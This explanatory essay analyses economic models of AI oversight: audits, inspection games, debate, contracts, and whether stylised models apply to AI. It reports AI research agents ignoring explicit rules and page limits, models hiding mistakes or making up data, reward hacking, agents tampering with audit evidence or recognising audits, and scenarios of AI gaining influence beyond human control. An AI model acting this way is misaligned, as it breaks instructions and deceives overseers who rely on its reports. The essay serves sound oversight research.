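# When stylized economic models of AI oversight tell us something real

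## What the models are and why AI researchers use them

Economic models of AI oversight are small mathematical games between someone who delegates work and an AI system that does it. They come from principal-agent theory, which studies what goes wrong when one party acts on another's behalf, as a manager does for shareholders. Economists worked out most of that theory in the 1970s and 1980s. AI researchers took it up in the late 2010s, and economists now model AI systems too. Nearly all of these models are stylized, meaning that their makers deliberately leave out most of reality to isolate a few causes.

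### A task that is hard to check

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems two research projects. Each system received the central question of an unpublished machine-learning paper, thousands of dollars' worth of credits and computing, and six days, and each produced a finished paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then assessed the results as conference reviewers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World.

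The reviewers judged the papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports that the team needed more than a hundred hours of reading logs to find out what the systems had done during the six days. The systems had ignored explicit rules on how long to explore, how often to seek automated reviews and how long the paper could be, and had left more than half of one budget unspent. Their own automated reviews had flagged many of the weaknesses that the experts later raised, and the systems had mostly responded by adding caveats. Few people who delegate a six-day job will spend a hundred hours checking it, and fewer still have someone to consult who has already done the same job by hand.

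Economists would call the research team the principal, which delegates a task and oversees it, and the AI system the agent, which does the task and may have other aims. The system's work over the six days is a hidden action. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) defines the hidden-action model as one in which the principal sees only an outcome that depends partly on the agent's choice and partly on chance, so a good outcome is evidence of good work but doesn't prove it. The flaws on file in the automated reviews are hidden information, which is available to the agent but not to the principal. Hidden information can also be about the agent itself. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an organization that cannot tell how well aligned a model is before adopting it.

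Kirgis and colleagues blame poor judgment, and nothing in the case shows that the systems were pursuing a different goal. Other incidents come closer to a conflict of aims. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reported that OpenAI had disclosed six cases in which its models hid mistakes or made up data.

A mechanism is a set of rules that fixes what each party may do or report and what follows from it. One of the simplest is a bonus for success. Suppose careful work costs the agent 2 and succeeds 90% of the time, while careless work costs nothing and succeeds 50% of the time. The principal sees only whether the work succeeded and cannot fine the agent. With a bonus *b*, taking care is worthwhile for the agent if 0.9*b* − 2 is at least 0.5*b*, so the bonus must be at least 5. If success is worth 20 to the principal, a bonus of 5 leaves it 0.9 × 15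 = 13.5 on average, compared with 0.5 × 20 = 10 with no bonus. So the principal offers 5 and the agent takes care. This is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own. The agent receives 4.5 on average for work that cost it 2, and economists call the surplus of 2.5 an agency rent. A principal who could watch the work would pay 2 and keep the rest.

### Three families of model

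Auditing models start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument about crime, that people break a rule when the gain exceeds the expected punishment. Suppose a violation gains the agent 10, the penalty is 100, and the detection probability (the chance that an inspection finds a violation that occurred) is one half. Then auditing one job in five is just enough to deter, since 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10. If the inspector is also a player, with its own costs, the result is an inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to check and an agent decides whether to comply. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets up such a game between two AI models, a solver and an auditor. In equilibrium, the auditor checks with a probability equal to the solver's gain from a bad answer divided by what the solver loses when an audit exposes one. With a gain of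 1 and a loss of 4, the auditor checks a quarter of the answers. If the loss rises to 10, it checks only a tenth, but the share of good answers stays the same because it depends only on the auditor's rewards.

In the second family, monitoring with rewards or penalties, the principal routinely gets some signal about the work and bases the rewards or penalties on it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) describes a principal who receives a first signal of the quality of an AI system's output and then decides whether to pay for a closer look. The monitor can itself be an AI. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models a weak but informed monitor that observes how a stronger system is biased, for instance by reading its chain of thought, and chooses either the stronger system's rewards or which actions that system can take.

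Debate works differently because the principal relies on a second agent to find faults. Two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, and the winner gets the reward. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. It rests on the hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. If so, honesty is the best strategy in equilibrium, and the judge only needs to follow the argument, even if it couldn't answer the question alone. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot judge unaided.

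All three families rely on the same idealizations, which also appear in the bonus example. The agent correctly works out which course pays better (rationality). Both parties can tell success from failure (observability). The principal can bind itself to a rule in advance and follow it later, so it pays the 5 once the work is done, even though it would then rather keep the money (commitment).

Recent work on AI keeps some of these idealizations and loosens others. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, assume that the developer commits to choosing an evaluator by lottery and that the agent understands the odds, but they let the agent tamper with the evidence. Rare audits then deter every kind of agent only if the evidence survives tampering, the agent cannot learn beforehand which evaluator was drawn, and the penalty can exceed the loss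 of the task's reward. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) instead loosens the assumption of rationality. It argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, and it treats the strength of the agent's response as something to measure. Nobody believes the idealizations are literally true, but philosophers of science have several accounts of how a false assumption can still be useful.

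### What a contract with an AI is

Nobody pays an AI system a cash bonus, so "contract" must mean something else. The word has at least three senses in this literature.

One sense is legal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail web platform. The instruction doesn't specify what the agent may do to reach that goal, what it must report, whether it may delegate work to other agents, or who is liable for harm. Agency law has answers to such questions when the agent is a person. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret.

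In most technical work, "incentive" means a training reward. The developer scores the system's behavior, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Agarwal and colleagues call an agent "incentivized" toward a behavior only when the training signal locally raises the probability of that behavior, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. An employee reads a bonus scheme and then decides how hard to work, whereas a training reward arrives after the act and changes the agent that will act next time. Incentives in this sense can still be useful for training. Their scheme, which keeps adjusting the rewards of solver and auditor, cut hallucinated answers to programming problems by as much as 52 percent on a small open model. They adjust the rewards because training does not generally settle at the game's equilibrium, so the result supports the method more than it supports the equilibrium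 analysis.

A contract can also be a set of permissions, and Bergemann and colleagues fit rewards and permissions into one formula. The agent receives its own payoff from an action plus whatever the mechanism adds. A finite addition represents a training reward, while minus infinity represents a forbidden action, such as opening a folder that a user has denied an AI system access to. They then look for mechanisms that are incentive compatible, meaning that honest reporting and obedience serve the agent's own interest. That interest need not be mental, since on one of the readings they offer, saying that an AI has preferences only means that its choices are coherent enough to look as if it is maximizing some quantity.

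Each sense of "contract" requires something different for the contract to bind. A legal contract needs a court and somebody with assets to lose. A reward needs a grader that the system cannot fool, and a permission needs software that the system cannot bypass.

### Alignment as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) made the comparison explicit. It starts from the complete contingent contract, an ideal agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align agent and principal perfectly, but economists have long held that people can almost never write one. The drafters cannot foresee every circumstance, and thinking further costs money. Some things that matter are impossible to describe or to prove in court, and the parties leave some gaps deliberately, expecting to renegotiate.

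Designers of reward functions face close counterparts of all these problems. They overlook side effects, limit the engineering effort they put in, and don't know how to express some goals as a reward that a system can learn from. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled around the point-scoring targets without finishing the race. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score without doing the intended task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and think it sensible to aim for the best incomplete reward, just as contract theorists look for the best incomplete contract.

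An obvious objection is that an AI system, unlike an employee with interests of her own, gets its goal from its designer and so shouldn't need incentives. "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" raises this objection and answers that the written reward and the intended goal differ, so a system that pursues the reward at the expense of the goal is already in conflict with its designer. The paper calls such a system weakly strategic. A strongly strategic system might also rewrite its reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people, and the paper regards what economics can offer there as more speculative.

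"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" takes its main proposal from law. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A worker whose contract pays per box and doesn't mention vases will walk around it, because courts and custom read an implied term into the contract and she knows she would face consequences for breaking the vase. The paper conjectures that any robust solution to alignment will need such outside norms, and that AI systems will have to learn to consult them. Learning the terms may be easier than getting systems to follow them, since the systems in the 2026 research trial exceeded a page limit they had been given in writing.

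*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls the 2018 paper mostly a conceptual framework. That description is fair, because the 2018 paper supplies a vocabulary and a list of results worth importing but proves no theorem about AI.

### Why a government institute pays for economic theory

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, has since funded this line of work. Its *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* appeared in August 2025 as part of the Alignment Project, a fund that the institute runs with companies, charities and other governments. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, on the project's site, explains that methods which work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Treating an AI system as a strategic player is a way to examine in advance whether a method would still work. The institute wants to know how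 a system would choose what to reveal, how to model players with limited reasoning power, and whether AI systems could collude or make binding commitments more easily than people can.

In the agenda, the institute also asks researchers to test the theory's assumptions. One example is the economist Gabriel Carroll's theorem that the best contract gives the agent a fixed share of the output when the principal does not know what actions the agent can take. The proof assumes that no available action can do the principal severe harm. That assumption is in doubt for an AI system, so the institute asks what the best mechanism would be without it.

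The fund's first round drew more than 800 applications, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects across many disciplines. One grant went to Bergemann, Morris and colleagues, who acknowledge it in their 2026 paper on alignment and control. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and says a similar program is unlikely in 2026.

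### The dispute over what the models can show

An open dispute began in 2019 over whether we can learn anything about very capable AI from models of this kind. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had described a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes it ever easier to pursue measurable goals, such as profit or fewer complaints to the police, and these goals drift away from what people want. In his scenario, systems that tend to expand their own influence also spread, until people can no longer take back control.

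In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson replied that Christiano's story was about agency failure, and that the large literature on the subject does not support it. Hanson argued that gains, rents and losses plausibly all grow roughly in proportion to the work delegated. For people to end up worse off than before, as in Christiano's story, the losses would have to exceed the gains. Economists have found that many things make agency harder, including hidden actions, noisy outcomes and agents who can coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things equal. Their models usually assume a perfectly rational agent, and the rents are still modest. Hanson doubted, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better with stupid ministers. He concluded that the burden of argument lies with those who say that AI is radically different.

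The point about rationality is weaker than it looks, because a model whose agents are all perfectly rational from the outset cannot show what happens as agents become smarter. Greater capability might also affect the factors Hanson lists, since a more capable system may be better at hiding what it does or at coordinating with others.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, took up the example of the child monarch. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, the future Richard III. Athitayawong of Ayutthaya became king at ten, and his chief administrator deposed him 36 days later. Armstrong argued that economists study agents who work under courts and competitors that punish gross betrayal, and that their results assume enforceable contracts. Without enforcement, he argued, most of the literature is no longer relevant. The examples prove that ministers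 can betray a child king, but not that able ministers endanger a child more than an adult, which would require comparing how often each loses the throne. The importance of enforcement also depends on the kind of contract. A training reward depends little on courts, but it too is useless once the developer has lost control of the training.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature in 2020 and consulted contract theorists. They found the models brittle, because conclusions often depend on details of the set-up and a result for one relationship may not hold for another. Agents smarter than their principals rarely appear, and a long search found two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Models in which the principal is unaware of some of the agent's possible actions are also rare. Carlier and Davidson also put Hanson's reading to Christiano,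 who rejected it. In his scenario, AI systems earn ordinary rents and do damage later with the influence they have accumulated. Principal-agent models do not represent that later stage, so on his account the literature neither contradicts nor supports him. Carlier and Davidson still thought that new models, built with AI in mind, could help to estimate how large the rents would be. They were also less worried than Armstrong about enforcement, since people would soon stop using AI systems that they could not hold to a contract. That holds only if people discover the failures while they can still stop using the systems.

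Hanson replied that he had made a claim about the burden of argument and had not called the literature strong evidence against Christiano. On brittleness, he said that economists constantly hear that their assumptions are unproven and that their conclusions depend on them, but that the same charge could be made against any theory in any field. He added that real agency relations are also full of unawareness, so anyone who thinks it changes the conclusions should build a model that shows it. One reader answered that the charge is weaker against physics than against economics, because physicists can send a probe to a planet millions of miles away and economists have no comparable success. Carlier and Davidson replied that they objected only to drawing conclusions about AI from models of other situations, not to economic theory in general.

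## How a model with false assumptions can still inform

Carlier and Davidson objected to drawing conclusions about AI from models of other situations. The step they distrusted belongs to an argument that almost everyone who applies a model makes, usually without writing it down:

1. In the model, the result follows from the assumptions.
2. The case at hand resembles the model in the ways that matter for the result.
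3. So the result holds in the case at hand, at least roughly.

Premise 1 is a matter of mathematics, but even mathematical errors can go uncorrected for decades. In 1929 Harold Hotelling argued that two competing shops on a street will both move to the middle. Fifty years later Claude d'Aspremont and two co-authors showed that no equilibrium in prices exists when the shops are too close together, so Hotelling's conclusion did not follow. If a customer's travel cost grows with the square of the distance, instead of in proportion to it, an equilibrium exists, but the shops no longer crowd together.

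Premise 2 is about the world, so no proof can establish it. Aydinonat's *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices* gives an example from trade theory. In a standard model, it can be proved that free trade makes wages exactly equal in two countries. Nobody expects that to happen, since shipping costs money and countries use different technologies. The theorem does not prove the weaker claim that economists are tempted to draw from it, that trade brings wages closer together. That claim needs its own support, from models with relaxed assumptions and from data.

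The audit calculation in the previous section has the same gap. Auditing one job in five deters an agent that knows the odds and weighs them correctly. Whether it deters a particular AI system depends on premise 2, and economists and philosophers disagree about what that premise requires.

### Whether the assumptions need to be true

Milton Friedman proposed dropping premise 2 in 1953. He argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what they want to explain, and that comparing its assumptions with reality adds no further test. In his best example, a physicist who assumes a vacuum correctly predicts the fall of a compact ball dropped from a roof, but not that of a feather. The assumption is false in both cases, so the physicist can find out where it causes errors only by checking the predictions.

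Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, accept that much. But they object that economists often use models to extrapolate to new situations, where nobody has yet tested the predictions. Anyone who trusts a model there must believe that its conclusions are accurate because its assumptions are accurate enough. This objection is serious for AI oversight because the UK institute funds theory with more capable systems in mind, and nobody has a record of predictions about those systems.

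Gibbard and Varian replace Friedman's test with the hypothesis that the assumptions are true to some degree of approximation, and that whenever they are that close to the truth, the conclusions are accurate enough for the purpose. This works well when small errors in the assumptions produce small errors in the result. Games can violate that condition badly, because a tiny difference in what one player wants can change its choice and therefore everyone else's.

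Many modelers deliberately exaggerate rather than approximate. Michael Spence built a model of education in which college has no effect on how well people work. He didn't believe this, but he wanted to see how a degree could raise a salary merely by showing employers who is able. Including a realistic amount of useful teaching would have made that effect harder to see. Gibbard and Varian call such a model a caricature. They think it can help us understand a situation if it exaggerates a real feature of that situation and the conclusion still holds when the theorist exaggerates in a different way.

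Russell Dancy, commenting on Gibbard and Varian's paper, replied that critics of mainstream economics accept selective models but reject its models as "not selective but fictional". Dancy has a point, because a caricature has to exaggerate something real. A model of an AI system that conceals its mistakes is a caricature only if real systems have at least a slight tendency to do so. The incidents OpenAI disclosed suggest that some do. There is less evidence of this kind for a model in which AI systems bargain with one another over the long-term future.

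### Isolated causes and imagined worlds

A caricature may exaggerate several things at once. Uskali Mäki, a philosopher and self-described scientific realist, defends a tidier idea, in which a theorist uses unrealistic assumptions to isolate a few causes from the rest, much as an experimenter does with laboratory controls. Nancy Cartwright's notion of a capacity explains why the result might hold elsewhere, since a cause that can produce an effect keeps that power from one situation to another. The idea works best in engineering, where a designer can test a new structure on paper because the general theory of such structures is already known and true.

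Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, doubts that economists' models isolate part of the real world by sealing off other influences. His example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which anyone can run with coins on a board of 64 squares. Dimes and pennies stand for two groups of people, and some squares stay empty. A coin is content if, say, at least a third of its neighbors are of its own kind, and a discontented coin moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content. Sharply separated districts nearly always form, although coins can be content in mixed ones. Sugden argues that sealing off influences on a real city, such as Norwich in England, would not turn it into a checkerboard. Schelling invented the grid rather than isolating it from anything real. If he had to attach each invented detail to his claim as a condition (if people lived on a grid, if they came in two colors),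 the claim would become a theorem and would no longer be about cities.

Isolation also requires that causes add up, as forces do in physics, so that a cause contributes the same effect alongside others as it has alone. The inspection game in the previous section is a counterexample. With a fixed rate of audits, a larger penalty deters more. If the auditor chooses the rate, a larger penalty only makes audits rarer, and the share of good answers doesn't change. Someone who had isolated the penalty by holding the audit rate fixed would therefore have predicted its effect wrongly for an institution where the auditor chooses the rate. Cartwright herself has come to doubt how widely economists' results apply outside their models, because economists have few general laws to draw on and so need many interlocking assumptions to derive anything.

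Sugden's own account starts from the fact that theorists construct worlds. His other example is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, in which sellers know the quality of each car and buyers know only the average. Every car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. But suppose the price is $1,000. Only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell. With quality spread evenly, the average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same is true at every other price, so no cars are sold. If sellers knew as little as buyers, trade would go ahead.

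No real market looks like this, and Akerlof offered almost no evidence about used cars. Sugden thinks readers still learn something by induction, much as someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore and Philadelphia expects to find it in Cleveland. He treats Akerlof's market as one more example, though an imaginary one, and the inference from it is stronger the more credible the imagined world is. Sugden compares this credibility to that of a realistic novel, whose characters never lived but behave as such people would. The model's assumptions should fit together, so a theorist should not assume that the same person calculates perfectly in one part of the model and acts out of habit in another. The assumptions should also agree with what is known about causes in the real world.

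Sugden admits that he has no complete account of credibility, and credibility is harder to judge when the characters are AI systems. Readers can tell whether a used-car dealer in a model behaves realistically because they have met people with something to sell. Almost nobody has dealt with a system more capable than its overseer, so a story about one may seem credible only because the system behaves like a clever human. Akerlof and Schelling also had an observed effect to explain, since nearly new cars do sell at a discount and American cities are segregated. A theorist who models future AI has causes and a predicted effect, but no observed effect to compare with the prediction.

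In *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* (2009), Sugden compared his account with the main alternatives and still preferred it. He granted, though, that many modelers see their work as conceptual exploration, in which they study models for their own sake. Such exploration can be useful, but it doesn't support any conclusion about an AI system.

### What agreement between models is worth

When nobody can say directly which false assumptions matter, theorists can change them and see whether the results change. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins recommended studying one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" if all the models lead to similar results.

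Levins gave one example of success and one of failure. Three quite different models, one built on explicit genetics, all implied that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a broader range of conditions. By contrast, a standard equation for population growth implies that species which multiply faster have smaller average populations. Levins traced this to a side effect of the equation, in which a high growth rate also makes a population shrink faster once it exceeds what its environment can support. Adding a single term for predators can reverse the result. He called it interesting but fragile, and thought nobody could assert it as a biological fact.

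Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, argue that much of theoretical economics consists of testing whether results survive changes in assumptions, even when economists call it something else. They sort assumptions into three kinds. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism of interest. Galilean assumptions exclude other known influences. Tractability assumptions only make the mathematics solvable, and a result that depends on them is suspect. Their main case is Paul Krugman's model, in which industry concentrates in one region when large factories are cheaper to run, firms have market power and transport is cheap. Krugman used a special formula for consumers' tastes. To avoid modeling a transport industry, he also assumed that a fraction of the manufactured goods shipped between regions "melts" on the way, like an iceberg. Later economists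 replaced both devices, and the main conclusions still held.

Critics have asked what robustness analysis can tell us about the world. The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that several false models may agree because of something they have in common. Kuorikoski and colleagues concede that robustness analysis teaches us only about models. But theorists usually trust some assumptions more than others, and they can reasonably trust a conclusion more after learning that it rests on the ones they trust. Sugden had similar doubts, and *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results* (Kuorikoski and Lehtinen 2009) answers that he treats models too literally as substitute worlds. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen see a model as an aid to reasoning, and robustness testing as a way to check whether that reasoning is reliable.

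Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, criticizes the intuition behind Levins's slogan, arguing that agreement among models with different false assumptions is just as puzzling if their conclusion is true as if it is false. If several bathroom scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the person on them weighed something else, because the weight causes the readings. The truth of a model's conclusion, however, does not cause the model to produce it. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, had already replied to an earlier criticism that models are rarely independent enough, but Harris finds their defense insufficient.

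Harris seems right that agreement among models is not like agreement among scales. Comparing models can still show which assumptions a result needs, which is valuable for AI oversight. But many of the models assume a rational agent and an overseer who keeps promises, so a result can hold across dozens of variations in the reward formula without anyone having tested either assumption.

### Critical assumptions and chameleons

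In *Economics Rules* (2015), the economist Dani Rodrik calls an assumption critical if changing it modestly, in a more realistic direction, would alter the conclusion. Other false assumptions are harmless. The same assumption can be harmless for one question and critical for another. Assuming perfect competition is harmless when asking whether a cigarette tax raises the price of cigarettes, since it does so under monopoly too, but critical when asking how a price ceiling affects sales. Competing firms sell less when a ceiling holds the price below the market level, but a monopolist may sell more. For example, a monopolist with unit costs of 2 who can sell 10 − *p* units at price *p* charges 6 and sells 4 units without a ceiling, but sells 5 units under a ceiling of 5.

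Rodrik's idea makes premise 2 easier to handle, because a user of the model has to check only whether the critical assumptions fit the case at hand. But nobody can tell which assumptions are critical just by looking at the model. Finding them requires varying the assumptions as Levins recommended, and a theorist who never tries a particular change won't discover that it matters.

Some authors also have reasons not to examine their assumptions. *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) describes models whose assumptions have dubious connections to the real world but whose conclusions people nevertheless apply to the economy without enough scrutiny. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) explains that such a model starts as a "bookshelf" model, whose terms seem to have something to do with reality and whose assumptions are not outlandish enough for readers to dismiss at once. It becomes a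 chameleon when someone takes it off the shelf and offers it as policy advice. If a critic attacks the assumptions, the defender replies that the model is only a theoretical exercise, that models should not be judged by their assumptions, or that the assumptions are standard in the literature, and then offers the same policy advice again once the critic has gone.

The same thing could happen in AI oversight. Suppose a theorist proves that random audits keep every agent honest and recommends an audit rate to developers. A critic observes that some systems might recognize an audit. The theorist answers that the result is only a benchmark, but the next policy brief cites the theorem and repeats the audit rate. The benchmark is sound, but it is wrong to present it as practical advice to developers and as only a benchmark to critics.

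People also use models to shift the burden of proof. Sam Peltzman's 1975 model of car safety implies that drivers with better protection will drive faster and have more accidents. Aydinonat imagines an economist who cites this model to ask a government to postpone a rule on face masks until it has evidence that the benefits will exceed the costs, including any extra risks people may take because they are wearing masks. The economist's only evidence is a simple model of drivers, yet the government has to gather the evidence about masks. Aydinonat argues that one unrealistic model is not enough to shift the burden of proof, though many models together with empirical research sometimes are. Hanson, who made a similar argument about AI, is in a better position than the imagined economist because he could draw on a large literature, but that literature is credible because of experience with people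 and firms.

### Five claims and the evidence for them

Much of the disagreement over false assumptions comes from treating all conclusions alike. The conclusion that something can happen needs the least support. One model is enough, provided that its ingredients could occur together in reality. Schelling's checkerboard model shows that sharp segregation can arise without either official policy or strong prejudice, though it does not show what caused segregation in any actual city.

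To prove that something cannot happen, a theorist has to cover every case that meets certain conditions. Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for turning individual rankings into a social ranking satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking requirements. People who design voting rules can still avoid this result by giving up one of the requirements. So anyone who cites an impossibility theorem has to show that the case at hand meets all its conditions and that none of them can be given up. These theorems are useful even when their conclusions don't hold in practice. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that receiving private information gives nobody a reason to trade if all traders are rational and this is common knowledge among them. If people do trade on private information, at least one of the conditions must be false, so economists can look for the explanation among those conditions.

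Claims about the direction of an effect require more knowledge of the world. Peltzman's model of drivers is unambiguous and its mechanism is plausible, but Aydinonat reports mixed evidence on whether drivers respond as it predicts. Supporting such a claim requires a result that still holds when the assumptions made for tractability are changed, evidence that the mechanism operates, and some reason to think that no stronger influence runs the other way.

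Even if drivers speed up when they wear seat belts, the belts may still save many lives, depending on the size of the effect. To find that size, someone has to measure the quantities in the model under conditions close to those where the answer will apply. The formulas that theorists choose for convenience often don't change the direction of an effect, but they usually change its size. A recommended audit rate of one in five needs the same kind of measurement. The previous section calculated that rate from invented figures, so it has no support outside that example.

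The conclusion that a design should be adopted is the hardest to support. It requires knowing roughly how large the effects are, what the scheme costs, how the alternatives compare and what happens when an assumption fails. The economists who designed spectrum auctions, for instance, proved theorems but also tested the rules in laboratory experiments. A developer who wants to adopt an oversight scheme likewise needs experimental evidence from systems like those the scheme will oversee.

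### Why the number of debaters might matter

Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, proves a theorem that illustrates these distinctions. In the model, several AI systems know the correct answer to a question with two possible answers, and a human does not. The systems answer one after another, and each sees the earlier answers. If they all agree, the human must accept their answer. Otherwise they debate for many rounds, and each system presents one piece of evidence for its own answer per round. The human then picks the answer that looks more probable. One system, selected at random from those that gave the chosen answer, receives a prize worth 1.

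The game has two remaining parameters, λ and ε, both small. Each piece of evidence for the false answer adds 1 to that answer's score in the human's mind, while each piece for the true answer adds 1 + λ, so λ measures how much easier it is to argue for the truth. Each system gains ε if the human ends up being right, and ε is negative for a system that benefits from the human being wrong. The human takes all evidence at face value, ignoring that interested parties selected it.

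Sornwanee assumes that λ is smaller than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of debaters, and that the debate lasts long enough to outweigh the human's initial opinion. The larger camp then always wins because it presents more evidence, so λ matters only when the camps are equal in size. Suppose that λ is positive and ε is negative, so that the truth has a slight advantage and the debaters are slightly hostile. The game is solved by backward induction, which means working out what the last debater will do in each situation and then reasoning back to the first.

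With three debaters, the last one joins the first two if they agree, because dissenting would forfeit any chance of the prize. If they split, it can make either answer win and has an even chance of the prize both ways, so its slight hostility leads it to lie. Suppose the first debater tells the truth. If the second agrees, the third will too, and the second has a one-in-three chance of the prize. If the second lies, the third will side with the lie, and the second's chance rises to one half, so it lies. The second also lies after a false first answer, since telling the truth would put it on the losing side. The first debater foresees that the truth will lose whatever it says, so it lies as well, and the human hears three identical false answers and no debate.

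With two debaters the outcome is the opposite. If the first lies, the second can force a tie by telling the truth. λ breaks the tie in favor of the truth, so the second wins the whole prize instead of having a half chance at it. If the first tells the truth, the second would lose the tie by lying. Both debaters therefore do best by telling the truth.

Sornwanee shows that the pattern holds for every even and odd number of debaters, as long as λ and ε are small enough, and that it reverses if λ is negative and ε positive. The induction also shows why. With an even number, ties are possible and the sign of λ settles them. With an odd number there are no ties, and the sign of ε settles what the last debater does when the rest are evenly split. The same reasoning covers the cases in which both numbers have the same sign, which Sornwanee's two theorems leave out:

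| Advantage of truth (λ) | Attitude to the human (ε) | Even number of debaters | Odd number of debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | all truthful | all false |
| negative | positive | all false | all truthful |
| positive | positive | all truthful | all truthful |
| negative | negative | all false | all false |

So the contrast between odd and even appears only if the two signs differ, though the numbers themselves can be arbitrarily small. With three debaters, the outcome depends on whether the last one prefers the human to be right or wrong, even if that preference is worth only a millionth of the prize to it. Gibbard and Varian's two-part hypothesis fails here, because assumptions that are almost exactly true can still give a completely wrong conclusion.

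The outcome also depends on the rules of the debate. If the organizer gives equal time to each side, as is usual in debates, instead of to each debater, a large camp has no advantage. If λ is also positive, the truth wins whenever anyone argues for it, and every debater tells the truth, whether their number is odd or even. If instead every debater on the winning side receives a full prize, two slightly hostile debaters will both lie, because the second no longer gains anything by exposing the first. And if three debaters answer at the same time, unanimous truth and unanimous falsehood are both equilibria, and the theory does not predict which will occur.

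The theorem is therefore of very little use for deciding how many AI systems to put in a debate. To apply it, a developer would need to know the signs of two quantities that may be too small to measure, and would have to use a judge who is swayed by sheer volume. Sornwanee concludes only that the right number depends on the agents and the problem. The result also has no bearing on theorems about debate in which the judge checks single steps of an argument.

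The model does show that certain outcomes are possible. Systems that know the truth and reason perfectly can all give the same false answer, so their agreement is not in itself evidence of honesty. Adding a debater can make matters worse. But while a single hostile system will always mislead a human who has to accept its answer, two that compete for one prize may both tell the truth. None of these possibilities was obvious beforehand, and one small model is enough to show each of them.

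### Questions to put to a model

Anyone who meets a new model of oversight can ask:

- Which assumption drives the result?
- Does the result survive a small change in that assumption?
- Does the case at hand satisfy it?
- Which of the five claims is the author making?

In the audit example, more audits raise the expected penalty whether inspections find many violations or few, but the audit rate needed to deter violations depends on how many they find. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 100, auditing one job in five is just enough if inspections find half of all violations. If they find only a quarter, the overseer must audit two jobs in five, and if they find fewer than one in ten, even auditing every job fails to deter. A developer who wants to use the recommended rate therefore has to measure the detection probability on its own systems. The calculation also depends on the overseer actually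 carrying out the audits, and an overseer who believes that the announcement has already deterred everyone would rather save the expense.

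## Whether the overseer can commit to its announced audits

Agents have less reason to obey if they expect the overseer to skip some of its announced audits. An overseer that can commit carries out those audits even when it would prefer to skip them, and a small game shows how much that ability matters.

### The inspection game

Suppose a violation gains the agent *g* if the overseer doesn't inspect and brings a penalty *P* if the overseer does. An inspection costs the overseer *c* and prevents the loss *L* that a violation would cause. Suppose also, until the next section, that inspections find every violation. Let *g* = 1, *P* = 4, *c* = 1 and *L* = 10.

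Without commitment, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the overseer always inspected, the agent would comply and the overseer would be paying for nothing. If it never inspected, the agent would always violate, and inspecting would pay. In equilibrium both choose at random, each with odds that leave the other indifferent:

- An agent facing inspection rate *q* earns (1 − *q*)*g* − *qP* on average from a violation and nothing from compliance. These are equal when *q* = *g*/(*g* + *P*), which is 20%.
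- An overseer facing violation rate *v* loses *vL* on average if it does not inspect and pays *c* if it does. These are equal when *v* = *c*/*L*, which is 10%.

As in the game between solver and auditor, the penalty affects only the inspection rate. Raising it from 4 to 9 halves inspections to 10% and leaves violations at 10%. Fewer violations are inspected, so the share of cases with an undetected violation rises from 8% to 9%. The overseer saves 0.1 per case on inspections but loses 0.1 more to violations, so its total cost stays at 1.

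If the overseer binds itself to an inspection rate slightly above 20% and the agent knows this, a violation loses the agent money on average. The agent therefore complies, and the overseer pays only for inspections.

| Overseer | Penalty | Inspections | Violations | Overseer's cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cannot commit | 4 | 20% | 10% | 1 |
| cannot commit | 9 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| can commit | 4 | just over 20% | none | 0.2 |
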